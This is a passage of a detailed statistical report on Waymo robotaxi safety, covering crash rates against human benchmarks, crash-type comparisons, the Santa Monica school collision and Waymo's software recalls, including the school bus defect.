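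| All four | 64 | 50.0 million | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower | 60 to 75% lower |

The range for all four cities follows from the 64 crashes. Chance typically moves a count of 64 by about 8, or one eighth. For 95 percent confidence, the rate ratio can be off by a factor of e^(1.96/√64):

1.28 / 4.06 = 0.315

0.315 × e^(±1.96/8) = 0.315 × e^(±0.245) = 0.25 to 0.40

Waymo's true rate was probably between a quarter and two fifths of the human rate, the interval Teoh and colleagues report. The human rate adds almost no uncertainty because it is based on more than 900,000 crashed vehicles. The table's ranges for single cities come from an exact method that suits small counts better.

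The two crashes in Austin are too few to show much about how Waymo compares with human drivers there. The paper puts the difference at 3 percent, and the institute's summary, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), puts it at 4 percent because of rounding. The 25 crashes in San Francisco are enough to suggest that Waymo had an advantage, but it may have been tiny.

The pooled human rate does not account for how Waymo's miles were divided among the four cities. Waymo drove most in Phoenix, which has the highest human crash rate. Human drivers covering the same miles in each city would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, or 67 percent fewer.

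The human mileage data are less reliable. Between 2023 and 2024, official mileage for the Phoenix area fell by almost a fifth, while San Francisco's rose by more than a quarter. Actual driving doesn't change that fast, and the researchers suspect a data error or a change in state reporting. If the comparison used only San Francisco's 2023 human crash rate, Waymo's advantage there would be 43 percent instead of 35 percent.

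### How much depends on judgment

The choice of which crashes to count creates more uncertainty than chance does. Of the 736 reports, 372 involve driverless Waymo cars. The researchers classified 25 of these as clearly reportable, 39 as possibly reportable and 308 as too minor. They counted the 39 possible cases to avoid understating Waymo's crash rate.

| Driverless Waymo crashes that count | Number | Per million miles | Compared with humans |
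|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| Clearly or maybe reportable (the study's choice) | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| All of them | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |

The bottom row is not a fair comparison because it counts every robotaxi crash, even a scrape, but only the human crashes reported to police. A headline can therefore use real data and still make Waymo look worse than human drivers.

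The researchers tested their classification of the crashes by looking for signs of police involvement in the reports. They found them in 68 percent of the crashes they had called reportable, 42 percent of those they had called possibly reportable and 16 percent of the rest. These results suggest that they counted too few robotaxi crashes, though they concluded that they had, if anything, counted too many. Police were involved in about 180 of the 736 crashes, more than the 159 that the researchers counted. About 92 of those 180 were crashes the researchers had dismissed.

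If the same percentages hold for driverless Waymo cars, police were involved in about 83 of their crashes, and the rate would be 59 percent below the human one. This estimate is probably too harsh on Waymo, since police may take an interest in a robotaxi's minor crash that they would ignore between two ordinary cars. Waymo would have needed 203 reportable crashes to match the human rate, so the researchers would have had to misjudge 139 of the 308 crashes they left out.

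### San Francisco's benchmark

Waymo finds a 90 percent reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, while the institute finds a 35 percent reduction in police-reportable ones. Part of the gap comes from counting different types of crashes, but most of it comes from using different benchmarks for human drivers. The next table compares the two benchmarks in injury crashes per million miles. The middle column shows the institute's rate divided by 0.68, the adjustment Waymo uses to allow for unreported crashes.

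| City | Institute's human rate | The same, corrected for unreported crashes | Waymo's human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.36 | 2.00 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.75 | 2.57 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.44 | 2.12 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.28 | 1.88 | 6.71 |

The two benchmarks agree closely in Phoenix and Los Angeles, which is reassuring because different people built them in different ways. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is more than three times as high as the institute's. The institute used the whole urban area, including Oakland and many suburbs. Waymo starts from the county and gives the most weight to the districts where its cars drive, which until recently were in the crowded city itself. Teoh and his co-authors acknowledge the mismatch.

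Waymo's choice is better in principle, since a downtown robotaxi should be compared with downtown drivers. But San Francisco accounts for 30 percent of Waymo's miles and 54 percent of the human injury crashes in its comparison, so the national figure depends heavily on the adjustment for one city. If the corrected suburban rate of 1.88 were right for San Francisco, Waymo's overall reduction would be 71 percent instead of 82. The true figure is likely closer to 82, at least for the earlier years. Waymo's San Francisco benchmark dropped from 7.25 to 6.71 between the March and June updates, as one would expect if its cars were spreading into quieter parts of the Bay Area.

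### Who writes the reports

Waymo's own studies and the institute's both rely on crash reports that Waymo writes. The reports often lack detail, and companies redact parts of most of them and all of some. Waymo also supplies the mileage figures, which no national rule requires it to report. So the institute made its own judgments but relied on Waymo's data. Two of the study's three authors had also written a checklist for this kind of study with Waymo researchers, though the institute funded the study itself.

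A company can leave information out of its crash reports. NHTSA reached a consent order in 2024 with Cruise, a rival robotaxi firm owned by General Motors, after Cruise failed to report fully on a crash in which its car hit a pedestrian. The crash and its aftermath ended Cruise's driverless service, which shows how much a company can lose if it is caught. Waymo considers it "highly unlikely" that it has missed any injury or airbag crash, because its sensors record every contact and NHTSA can act against it for gaps in reporting.

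Outside checks mostly support Waymo. People outside the company file the insurance claims, and police officers write the reports that confirm serious injuries. With 64 crashes, Waymo's cars would match the human crash rate only if they had driven under 16 million miles instead of 50 million. An error that large would be hard to hide because California's regulators collect their own mileage figures.

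The hub counts a crash only if something touched the Waymo. If a robotaxi stops suddenly and two cars behind it collide with each other, neither Waymo's count nor the matching human count includes the crash. Waymo also leaves out crashes that happen while its car is parked in a legal space, as police data do for parked cars generally.

### Which human drivers

The human benchmark includes drunk, sleepy and texting drivers. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, cited such failings when he called Waymo's cars safer than people "on a limited scale". According to the study, a lower crash rate does not make a robotaxi "safe", because the comparison is with how people drive on average, not how well a person could drive.

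Waymo replies that it wants to know how its cars change the roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Both points are fair, and the average driver is roughly the right comparison for a rider choosing between a robotaxi and a stranger's car. But a parent deciding whether a careful 40-year-old should drive the children to school needs a comparison with careful drivers. By the institute's figures, that driver would have to crash less than a third as often as average to match Waymo, which some people probably do. In the simulated emergencies from Chandler, the model of an attentive driver did nearly as well as Waymo's software, so the gap between Waymo and a careful human is probably much smaller than 68 percent.

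Professional drivers would be another useful benchmark, but Waymo says no public data cover taxi and ride-hail drivers across the full range of crashes. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared robotaxis with human-driven ride-hail cars in San Francisco and found that Waymo's crashed less often per mile, though the comparison covered only about a million driverless Waymo miles.

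### Cars with nobody inside

The institute counted 64 driverless Waymo crashes. In 31 of them the car was empty, so it had no passengers to hurt, and 25 of those 31 crashes only damaged property. Of the 33 crashes with someone in the Waymo, 18 only damaged property.

Waymo had 21 crashes with an injury or an unknown outcome, 75 percent fewer per mile than human drivers. If every car had carried someone, and the outcomes had been like those of the occupied cars, it would have had about 29, or 66 percent fewer. By this estimate, empty cars account for some of Waymo's advantage on injuries, but well under half. Waymo points out that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes are down 82 percent, the same as injury crashes.

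Waymo's crash rate per mile also includes miles driven without passengers, which lowers the rate. If nearly 48 percent of its miles were empty everywhere, as they recently were in California, its injury rate of 0.67 per million miles would become about 1.3 per million miles with a passenger, still 66 percent below the human benchmark of 3.77. This comparison is tough on Waymo because human taxi drivers also drive without passengers.

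Waymo argues that its service could increase total crashes only if it raised overall driving by more than 80 percent, but that threshold is too low for some trips and too high for others. A robotaxi that replaces a private car could drive more than five times as far and still cause fewer injury crashes. One that replaces a train ride, or makes possible a trip that nobody would otherwise have taken, adds some risk from the first mile.

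### Freeways and fast roads

These comparisons all use surface streets, so they don't show how safe Waymo's cars are on freeways. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison and plans to publish one when it has enough. Leaving freeways out is fairer than including them, because people crash less often per mile on freeways, and those miles would lower the human crash rate that Waymo is compared with. Teoh and his co-authors state that Waymo did no driverless driving on freeways during the period they studied. Waymo employees were already riding on Phoenix freeways in 2024, but those miles were probably few.

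A subtler problem is that surface streets vary a lot in speed. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the institute's sample happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human crashes. About a fifth of the human crashes happened on non-freeway roads with limits above 45, and Waymo had no crashes on such roads. Crashes at high speed are more likely to kill or injure, so part of Waymo's low injury rate may come from driving on slower roads. Nobody publishes human mileage by speed limit, so researchers can't correct for this directly, although Waymo's weighting by neighborhood should partly correct for it.

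Light and weather might matter too. About 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of human drivers' crashes. This could mean that Waymo's cars see worse at night or that they do a larger share of their driving then. The same lack of mileage data leaves the explanation unclear.

Even a freeway crash rate would have missed the incidents behind California's ban, since the cars hit nothing.

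### Deaths

Waymo does not give a separate rate for fatal crashes, saying it has driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison. It argues that its cars avoid the main causes of death on the road, such as speeding and drunk driving. Its cars do avoid these, but the drivers around them may still speed or be drunk.

The Standing General Order data contained no fatal crash of a Level 4 car between July 2021 and December 2024. In the institute's four urban areas, about 2.2 human drivers were involved in a fatal crash for every 100 million miles on surface streets. At that rate, human drivers would be expected to have about one fatal crash over Waymo's 50 million miles, and would have about a one in three chance of having none. The absence of fatal crashes was therefore weak evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer of them than human drivers.

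In January 2025 in San Francisco, a speeding car hit a line of vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a dog and a passenger in another car. Nobody blamed the Waymo, but Shaban, a reporter for NBC Bay Area, described the crash as the first fatal one in the United States to involve a car with no one in the driver's seat.

The hub's data give a rough upper limit on Waymo's fatal crashes through June 2026. Waymo counts only three crashes with a serious injury or a death, so at most three were fatal, unless another is among the cases still waiting for a police report. At the institute's human rate, drivers covering 271 million miles would have been in about six fatal crashes. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have three or fewer about 15 percent of the time. If the San Francisco crash was Waymo's only fatal one, the comparable figure is the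 chance of one or fewer, which is under 2 percent. The evidence on deaths therefore favors Waymo, but how strongly depends on the number of fatal crashes, which the company has not published. The 275-million-mile rule doesn't apply because it assumes a record without deaths, and Waymo's now includes at least one.

These figures do not include a later death. On August 7, 2026, a man stepped into the road in Dallas, was hit by a car, and then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). According to Alvarez's *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (2026), the SUV that hit him was traveling at about 35 miles an hour in a 30 zone and threw him roughly nine meters. Waymo said its empty car was going 24 miles an hour when it detected him 46 meters away on the far side of the road. It began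 to slow in case he crossed, and was going about 5 miles an hour when he hit its left rear side. It then stopped immediately. The man died in the hospital. Police said nobody was at fault.

Waymo supplied the speeds and distances, but security camera footage showed the SUV hitting him first. Dallas is not one of the hub's five areas, so Waymo's published comparison will include his death only if the company adds the city.

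## Careful driving and skilled driving: what the crash types show

Two drivers can have the same crash rate for different reasons. One drives defensively, keeping a long gap, slowing down for anything odd and waiting for a wide opening before turning left. The other relies on human-level skill, the ability to interpret an unfamiliar scene and act on it as a competent person would. This driver might notice that a parked van's front wheels have started to turn and work out that it is about to pull out.

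Waymo's cars crash far less often than people do, and caution and constant attention might explain most of the difference. If so, the cars' advantage should be smaller in places where slowing down doesn't keep anyone safe, such as a freeway lane or the approach to a fire.

Crash types help to separate careful driving from skilled driving as explanations for Waymo's low crash rate. A driver who never looks away should almost never run off the road or into the car ahead, even if they are poor at predicting what other people will do. Avoiding turning and crossing traffic depends more on judging intentions, and avoiding hidden dangers depends on expecting them. Waymo also tested the explanations by accident when it made its cars bolder. If timidity had been keeping the crash rate down, crashes should have risen afterward.

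### Which crashes disappear

Doyeon Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types instead of the number of crashes per mile. Suppose one in eight human crashes involves a single vehicle, but only one in sixteen robotaxi crashes does. Finding that difference doesn't require mileage, so Jang could include companies that don't publish theirs. The drawback is that the share of one crash type can be low just because other types are common. A robotaxi that other cars often hit could have a small share of single-vehicle crashes even if it also often ran into poles.

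Jang identified 2,450 distinct crashes in the federal reports that companies file under the Standing General Order. Only 828 of these could be compared with human crashes, because the national sample of police-reported human crashes ends in 2024. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the company's description of each crash and sorted it into the categories that federal statisticians use for human drivers. Of the 828 cars, 576 were driverless by the broader of Jang's two definitions, and 79 percent of those were Waymo's.

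Jang filtered out the minor bumps in two ways. One filter kept crashes with an injury, a tow or an airbag, and the other kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Two differences held up under both:

- Single-vehicle crashes made up between 0.19 and 0.56 times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones.
- Turn-across-path crashes, in which one vehicle turns across the path of another, usually an oncoming one, made up between 0.23 and 0.46 times as large a share.

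Teoh and colleagues, researchers at the insurance institute, had Waymo's mileage, so they could compare rates directly. The middle column below is the human rate from their study multiplied by Waymo's 50 million driverless miles.

| Type of crash | Waymo's crashes | Human drivers over the same miles | Difference | Range that chance allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo rear-ends another vehicle | 2 | 22 | 91% lower | 63 to 98% lower |
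| Another vehicle rear-ends the Waymo | 13 | 22 | 40% lower | 65% lower to 3% higher |
| T-bone or angle | 23 | 59 | 61% lower | 41 to 74% lower |
| Sideswipe | 9 | 39 | 77% lower | 55 to 88% lower |
| Only one vehicle involved | 4 | 27 | 85% lower | 60 to 94% lower |
| Cyclist involved | 3 | 2.5 | 19% higher | 62% lower to 3.7 times as high |

The two rear-end rows cover crashes between two vehicles. Waymo's single-vehicle crash rate was 85 percent below the human rate and its overall crash rate was 68 percent below, so single-vehicle crashes' share of Waymo's crashes was about 0.47 times the human share. That is within Jang's range, but the two studies use many of the same reports, so they aren't independent evidence.

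Waymo's cars have almost no single-vehicle crashes, as one would expect of a driver who is always sober and awake. Eric Teoh gave a similar explanation in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), saying that the cars don't get drunk or distracted and, as far as he knows, don't speed. He added, "They have never run off the road into trees". Staying on the road still takes good sensing and control, but little insight into other people.

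Left turns should be a better test of skill, because the driver has to judge what oncoming traffic will do. But a robotaxi can also avoid left-turn crashes by waiting for a much larger gap or choosing routes with fewer left turns. Neither study counts turns, so a low share of turning crashes could come from either skill or caution.

The turning result is also the less secure of Jang's two findings. The language model put about 74 percent of crashes in the right category overall. It labeled too many crashes as single-vehicle, so the true share of those is even lower. Jang had no correct labels to check the turning crashes against. The model would have had to miss more than half of them to create the whole difference, which seems unlikely. But the gap shrank when Jang skipped the model and counted every crash in which either vehicle was turning left or making a U-turn. It vanished in a version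 of that count that adjusted the human crashes to resemble those in the places where automated cars drive.

Another apparent difference came from using tows to identify serious crashes. At first, the share of reversing crashes looked ten times as high for driverless cars as for people, which would suggest that robotaxis handle tight spaces poorly. But companies send a tow truck whenever a driverless car can't resume driving by itself, so even a scrape could count as a serious crash. Once Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes were left in the sample.

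Some of these counts show little. The three crashes in the cyclist row are compatible with either a large advantage or a large disadvantage relative to human drivers. Companies also have to report light contact with a cyclist that people might never mention to the police.

### Who hits whom

Every rear-end crash between two cars has one striking car and one struck car, so across all human drivers the ratio of striking to struck is exactly 1. For driverless cars in the more serious rear-end crashes, Jang found a ratio of 0.121, with a plausible range of 0.05 to 0.23. They hit the car ahead about once for every eight times that someone hit them from behind.

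This ratio relies on the assumption that how often other drivers run into a car depends mainly on how much it is on the road, so hits from behind can stand in for the missing mileage. The method, called quasi-induced exposure, fails if the car's own behavior makes those hits more likely. In 10 million miles, human drivers rear-end someone about four times and are rear-ended about four times. A robotaxi that rear-ended others as often as humans do, but braked so erratically that 33 drivers ran into it, would also score 4/33, or 0.121.

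Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, reports that sudden braking and unpredictable maneuvers in cars from Waymo and its rival Zoox injured test drivers, some of whom needed months off work.

Jang tested for this by checking whether the cars were stationary when the other vehicle hit them. In rear-end crashes, driverless cars were stationary 52 percent of the time and human-driven ones 65 percent, and Jang concluded that the data showed no sign of the problem. The check is weak, because a car that brakes hard in flowing traffic is often still moving when the one behind hits it, so abrupt braking could produce the lower figure for driverless cars.

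The comparison by mileage is more reassuring, because Waymo's cars were rear-ended 13 times and human drivers would have been rear-ended about 22 times over the same distance. If sudden stops do cause some of those 13 crashes, something else more than makes up for it, perhaps the slower streets where Waymo mostly drove. With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate could equal the human rate, but it is very unlikely to be several times higher. Waymo's car was the striking car in two crashes, and dividing those by the 13 gives a ratio of 0.15, close to Jang's.

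The companies' wording also affects who seems to be at fault. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car did the striking in 26 crashes, but the language model, using the companies' descriptions, identified it as the striking car in only seven of them. Jang therefore based the ratio on the contact data. Teoh and colleagues used the descriptions to judge that Waymo's car was, or might have been, the main contributor in only 10 of its 64 driverless crashes, so that number could be somewhat low.

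At junctions and in sideswipes, driverless cars were far more likely than human-driven ones to be standing still at the moment of impact.

| Type of crash | Driverless car stationary | Human-driven car stationary |
|---|---|---|
| Both going straight on crossing roads | 20% | 0.4% |
| One turns into the other's path | 42% | 5% |
| Sideswipe, same direction | 65% | 6% |

Part of this is probably good defensive driving. A car that detects a likely collision and stops adds no speed of its own to the impact, and if the other driver kept coming, it may have done all it could. But a car may also have stopped halfway through an intersection because its software could not work out what to do, where a skilled driver would have cleared the intersection or pulled aside. The reports record that the car was stopped, but seldom whether stopping there was sensible.

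### A school street in Santa Monica

The most closely examined test of Waymo's caution was a collision with a student in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026, at about 8:30 a.m. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives the basic facts. A Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school. Now empty, it turned left and drove north on 24th Street at 17 miles an hour. Five vehicles were waiting at a stop sign in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, went around its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban.

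The Waymo braked and hit her near its front-right headlight. She was crossing from the car's left, so she had almost cleared its path. She fell, then walked to the curb with minor injuries.

According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed the car from about 17 to under 6 miles an hour before contact. In Waymo's model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. Impact energy grows with the square of the speed, so the human driver's car would have hit her with more than five times as much. If the comparison is right, quick braking may well have spared her a serious injury.

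At the dry-road braking rate in the earlier stopping-distance table, a car needs about 3.7 meters to slow from 17 to 6 miles an hour and 1.4 meters to slow from 17 to 14. A car going 17 miles an hour covers the 2.3-meter difference in 0.3 seconds, so the claim depends on the assumption in Waymo's model that a person would start braking about that much later than the robotaxi did.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, thinks reaction time is the wrong thing to compare. He argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that a careful and competent driver would have slowed before the girl came into view, because children stepping out between cars are a normal part of school drop-off. Waymo's model starts only once the danger is visible, at whatever speed the software chose. Koopman adds in Axios'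 *Robot vs. human* (2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes but older drivers have much better safety records, and that a careful person might have taken another street.

The same arithmetic can test this argument. Assuming the software reacts in half a second, the girl appeared about 7.5 meters ahead of the car. The table shows estimates of what would have happened at lower speeds if she had appeared at the same distance.

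| Speed when she appears | Waymo's software | Attentive human, 0.3 seconds slower |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | Hits her at 6 mph | Hits her at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | Hits her at about 9 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

Different assumptions about reaction time change these results by a mile an hour or two. Waymo's software did better than the modeled human at the same speed, but a slower-reacting human who approached at 12 miles an hour would have done better than the software did at 17. The software probably needed to be going only two miles an hour slower.

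Whether 17 miles an hour was too fast depends partly on the speed limit. The collision happened in a 25-mile-an-hour zone, about 12 meters past the end of a 15-mile-an-hour zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) concluded that the car had probably been over the 15-mile-an-hour limit moments earlier. That is possible, but the car had just turned left from a stop sign and may have been speeding up. Gentle acceleration would take it from 15 to 17 in the few meters between the end of the slower zone and where it braked.

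The same acceleration makes it hard to judge how cautious the car was. Its speed of 17 mph was well below the 25 mph limit. The software may have slowed for the school, or the car may not have reached its normal speed yet. Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should share video showing what the girl was doing before she emerged.

NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, is asking Koopman's question. Its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an inquiry on January 28 into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the time of day, the nearby school and the children around it. The inquiry covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles and also examines how the cars behave in school zones and what they do after a collision. The NTSB is investigating separately and had not determined a cause when it released its preliminary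 report in March.

In Dallas, Waymo's car began slowing for a man on the far side of the road in case he crossed, so the software can be cautious about a person it can see. Santa Monica was harder because the girl was hidden, and the clues were a crossing guard, other children and a line of cars at 8:30 on a school day. Slowing for those clues is careful driving, but it takes skill to understand what they mean, so caution and skill are largely inseparable in this case.

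### From deferential to assertive

Caution also causes delays that crash counts omit. Motor1's *The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move* describes a woman who sat behind two Waymos at an intersection for 50 minutes before calling the police. A San Francisco rider told the Wall Street Journal that she used to avoid Waymo downtown, after her Waymo waited several minutes behind a double-parked vehicle while people unloaded furniture.

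Waymo responded by changing how its cars drive. By June 2025, some were beginning to roll forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had almost finished crossing, according to SFist's *Your Waymo May Be Driving More Like a Human* (2025). William Riggs, a University of San Francisco engineering professor who had been documenting the cars' behavior, saw "a lot more anticipation and assertiveness". In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He said Waymo needed this to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that overly passive cars become disruptive.

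Some of the new behavior was more than confident driving. The host of WHRO's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), a radio interview with the Journal's reporter, described abrupt lane changes and illegal U-turns. One San Franciscan told the Journal that she makes rolling stops herself, but only when it's safe. She didn't want to be stuck behind a Waymo making a full stop on an empty street, but she didn't entirely trust the cars to judge the risk.

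The crash figures suggest that Waymo's cars handled assertive driving reasonably well. The rate of injury crashes was lower between April and June 2026, when the cars were driving more boldly, than before. If the low crash rate had depended on timidity, it should have risen. Waymo also changed other things in that period, including its software and the neighborhoods it served, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of assertiveness. But a car that edges through a crosswalk behind a pedestrian, or pulls out around a delivery van, has to predict what other people will do, and it would have more collisions if it did that badly. The lower crash rate is the best statistical evidence that Waymo's software has some skill in ordinary city traffic.

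### The case that caution is most of safety

Most dangerous driving is easy to recognize. Drivers speed, drink, follow too closely and look at their phones, and none of these mistakes comes from misunderstanding a complicated scene. A machine that never made them would prevent many crashes. In the simulated Chandler emergencies, the modeled attentive driver removed most of the serious-injury risk without any special insight.

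At city speeds, a cautious driver can also be safe without recognizing everything in the road. If Waymo's software detects an object it can't identify, the car can usually stop before reaching it, whether it's a mattress or a sleeping dog. A passenger who wants to get home unhurt has little reason to care whether the software identified the object.

Cautious driving also takes more intelligence than it seems. A car that braked for every pedestrian on the sidewalk would be useless, and one that gives a cyclist extra room has predicted that the cyclist might swerve. On this view, defensive driving at Waymo's scale requires much of the skill that critics say is missing, and demanding human-level skill as well would delay a service that already prevents injuries.

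### The case that caution hides weak understanding

Crash counts include a robotaxi's misunderstanding only if it leads to a collision. A robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus when no child is crossing has made a serious mistake that the crash count leaves out. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Other people prevent some of these errors from becoming crashes by jumping back or braking, so the robotaxis' good crash record may be partly due to their reactions.

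The known errors also occur where a driver needs to interpret a scene. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a recall query over school buses in November 2026. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo's recall later that month covered closed freeway lanes and intersections where a person directs traffic. In a July 2026 letter to the industry, quoted by Claims Journal, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, described driverless cars entering active emergency scenes and failing to recognize flares, smoke and flashing lights. A new driver would recognize most of these at once. If the software lacked only caution, its mistakes should be spread more evenly across ordinary traffic.

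Stopping can also shift the danger to other people. Morrison's letter says that driverless cars have blocked ambulances and firefighters. If a patient dies because a driverless car delayed an ambulance, no crash database links the death to the car.

This second case is strong on unusual scenes but doesn't explain the safety record over the first 270 million miles. Waymo's cars meet turning vans, jaywalkers and double-parked trucks all day, and a system with no grasp of traffic could not handle them so often with so few injuries, especially after Waymo made it bolder. The software seems to be skilled in common situations and cautious in many others, with gaps where the right action depends on what a scene means. Whether those gaps are tolerable depends on how often the cars meet such scenes and whether stopping is a safe response.

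Freeways would be the best test, because a car can't simply stop there when it is unsure. If Waymo's advantage comes mainly from caution, it should shrink at 65 miles an hour, and the most useful measure would be how often other drivers rear-end its cars. Waymo hasn't yet published that comparison, which won't include the freeway miles its cars now drive with specialists aboard.

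## Recalls and failures that returned after a fix

Waymo's own recall filings contain the clearest accounts of what its software gets wrong. NHTSA's form suits carmakers with millions of customers but fits a robotaxi fleet badly. Waymo owns all its cars, so it enters "No Dealers" and "No Owners" in the fields for notification dates. It lists 100 percent of the recalled vehicles as having the defect because they all run the same software.

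A recall of 3,871 robotaxis means Waymo changes code or the rules about where the cars may go. The cars keep carrying passengers in the meantime.

Waymo has filed eight recalls since the start of 2024. Press counts differ, partly because some writers merge filings. Hogan, for example, counts the two filed on November 19, 2026 as one.

| Filed | Vehicles | Defect and cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
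| February 2024 | 444 | Two cars hit the same pickup truck minutes apart, because the software mispredicted how a truck towed at an angle would move | Software update |
| June 2024 | 672 | A car hit a utility pole in a Phoenix alley, because the software underrated the damage and the map lacked the road's edge | Software and map update |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Cars could hit gates, chains and similar barriers | Software release of November 2024 |
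| December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars stopped for school buses, then drove on too early, because they calculated that they were in the bus's way | Software update |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Cars slowed for flooded lanes on faster roads but did not stop | Limits on where and when the cars drive, with a final remedy to follow |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Cars drove into freeway work zones, because they gave priority to avoiding other hazards or did not recognize the zone | Freeway driving suspended, then a software update |
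| November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving | Freeway driving suspended, with no final remedy by the end of the month |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars did not stay stopped for a police officer's hand signals | Software update |

Waymo often fixes the software before it files a recall. Its recall over collisions with gates, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), covered only software older than a release of November 7, 2024, so Waymo declared the defect six months after it began replacing the code. NHTSA had been investigating such collisions since May 2024 and closed the case in July 2025, after Waymo's recalls.

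Waymo had no software repair when it filed three of its four 2026 recalls, so it kept its cars away from situations where the problems could occur. All three concern faster roads, where slowing down to reassess is less useful than on city streets.

### School buses

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm. Other drivers must stop and wait until the lights go off and the arm folds back. On many roads this applies to oncoming traffic too.

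Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On August 20, 2025, Waymo issued a software release that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do, and most of the fleet had it by mid-September. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the change interacted with the existing feature so that a car would stop for a school bus, calculate from the new predictions that it was in the bus's way, and drive off while children might still be crossing.

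Moving aside for a bus is considerate, and the old feature had caused no known trouble of this kind until the release, when an update to another part of the software changed the information it relied on.

The first event that Waymo later traced to the defect happened on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour and then passed a bus whose arm was still out. A video from Atlanta that month showed a worse case. According to NHTSA, the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, past the arm that keeps children from walking too close to the bumper, and down the bus's left side past the stop arm. Students were getting off on the right. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17.

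Waymo's engineers had noticed by then that its cars were passing stopped school buses more often. A safety committee approved an urgent update on October 30, and Waymo installed it across the fleet between November 5 and November 17. The company filed the recall on December 10. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the defect and no collisions. The Austin school district listed 19 instances and wrote to NHTSA that a student was still in the road in one of them, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*.

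The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so it covered perhaps 12 to 16 million miles between the first known event and the repair. Throughout that time, people in Austin were documenting the problem with cameras on their buses.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the Austin school district had counted five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, although the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at the start and end of the day until they obeyed the law.

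One incident came nearly two months after the update, so an incomplete rollout can't explain it. On January 12, 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

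The Waymo correctly stopped for the bus, then passed it after a person gave a wrong answer to the car's query. Waymo's update had changed how the car weighs blocking a bus against waiting for it, but did not prevent the car from acting on a wrong answer. Five human drivers also passed the same bus that morning, four of them while the Waymo was stopped.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the 2025 remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026), a post on a small blog that quotes the filing, reports that NHTSA said "a majority" of the incidents it had identified occurred after November 17, 2025, the day Waymo finished the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

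NHTSA has opened a query but has not concluded that the remedy failed. The fact that a majority of the incidents came after the update doesn't settle the question, because the two periods are so unequal. About eight weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the rollout, and about 36 weeks of school followed before NHTSA opened the query. The fleet was also driving nearly twice as far each week by the spring of 2026, so the cars would have met up to nine times as many buses after the update as before. At that upper limit, about 90 percent of the incidents would fall in the later period if the update had changed nothing. If only slightly more than half did, the rate per mile fell by almost 90 percent. The public doesn't know which is closer, since NHTSA hasn't released the total.

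Waymo's reply is just as hard to evaluate, because a citation requires a police officer or school district to notice a violation and pursue it, and schools were closed for part of the time since March. But Austin had been issuing citations readily, so eight months without one probably reflects some real improvement.

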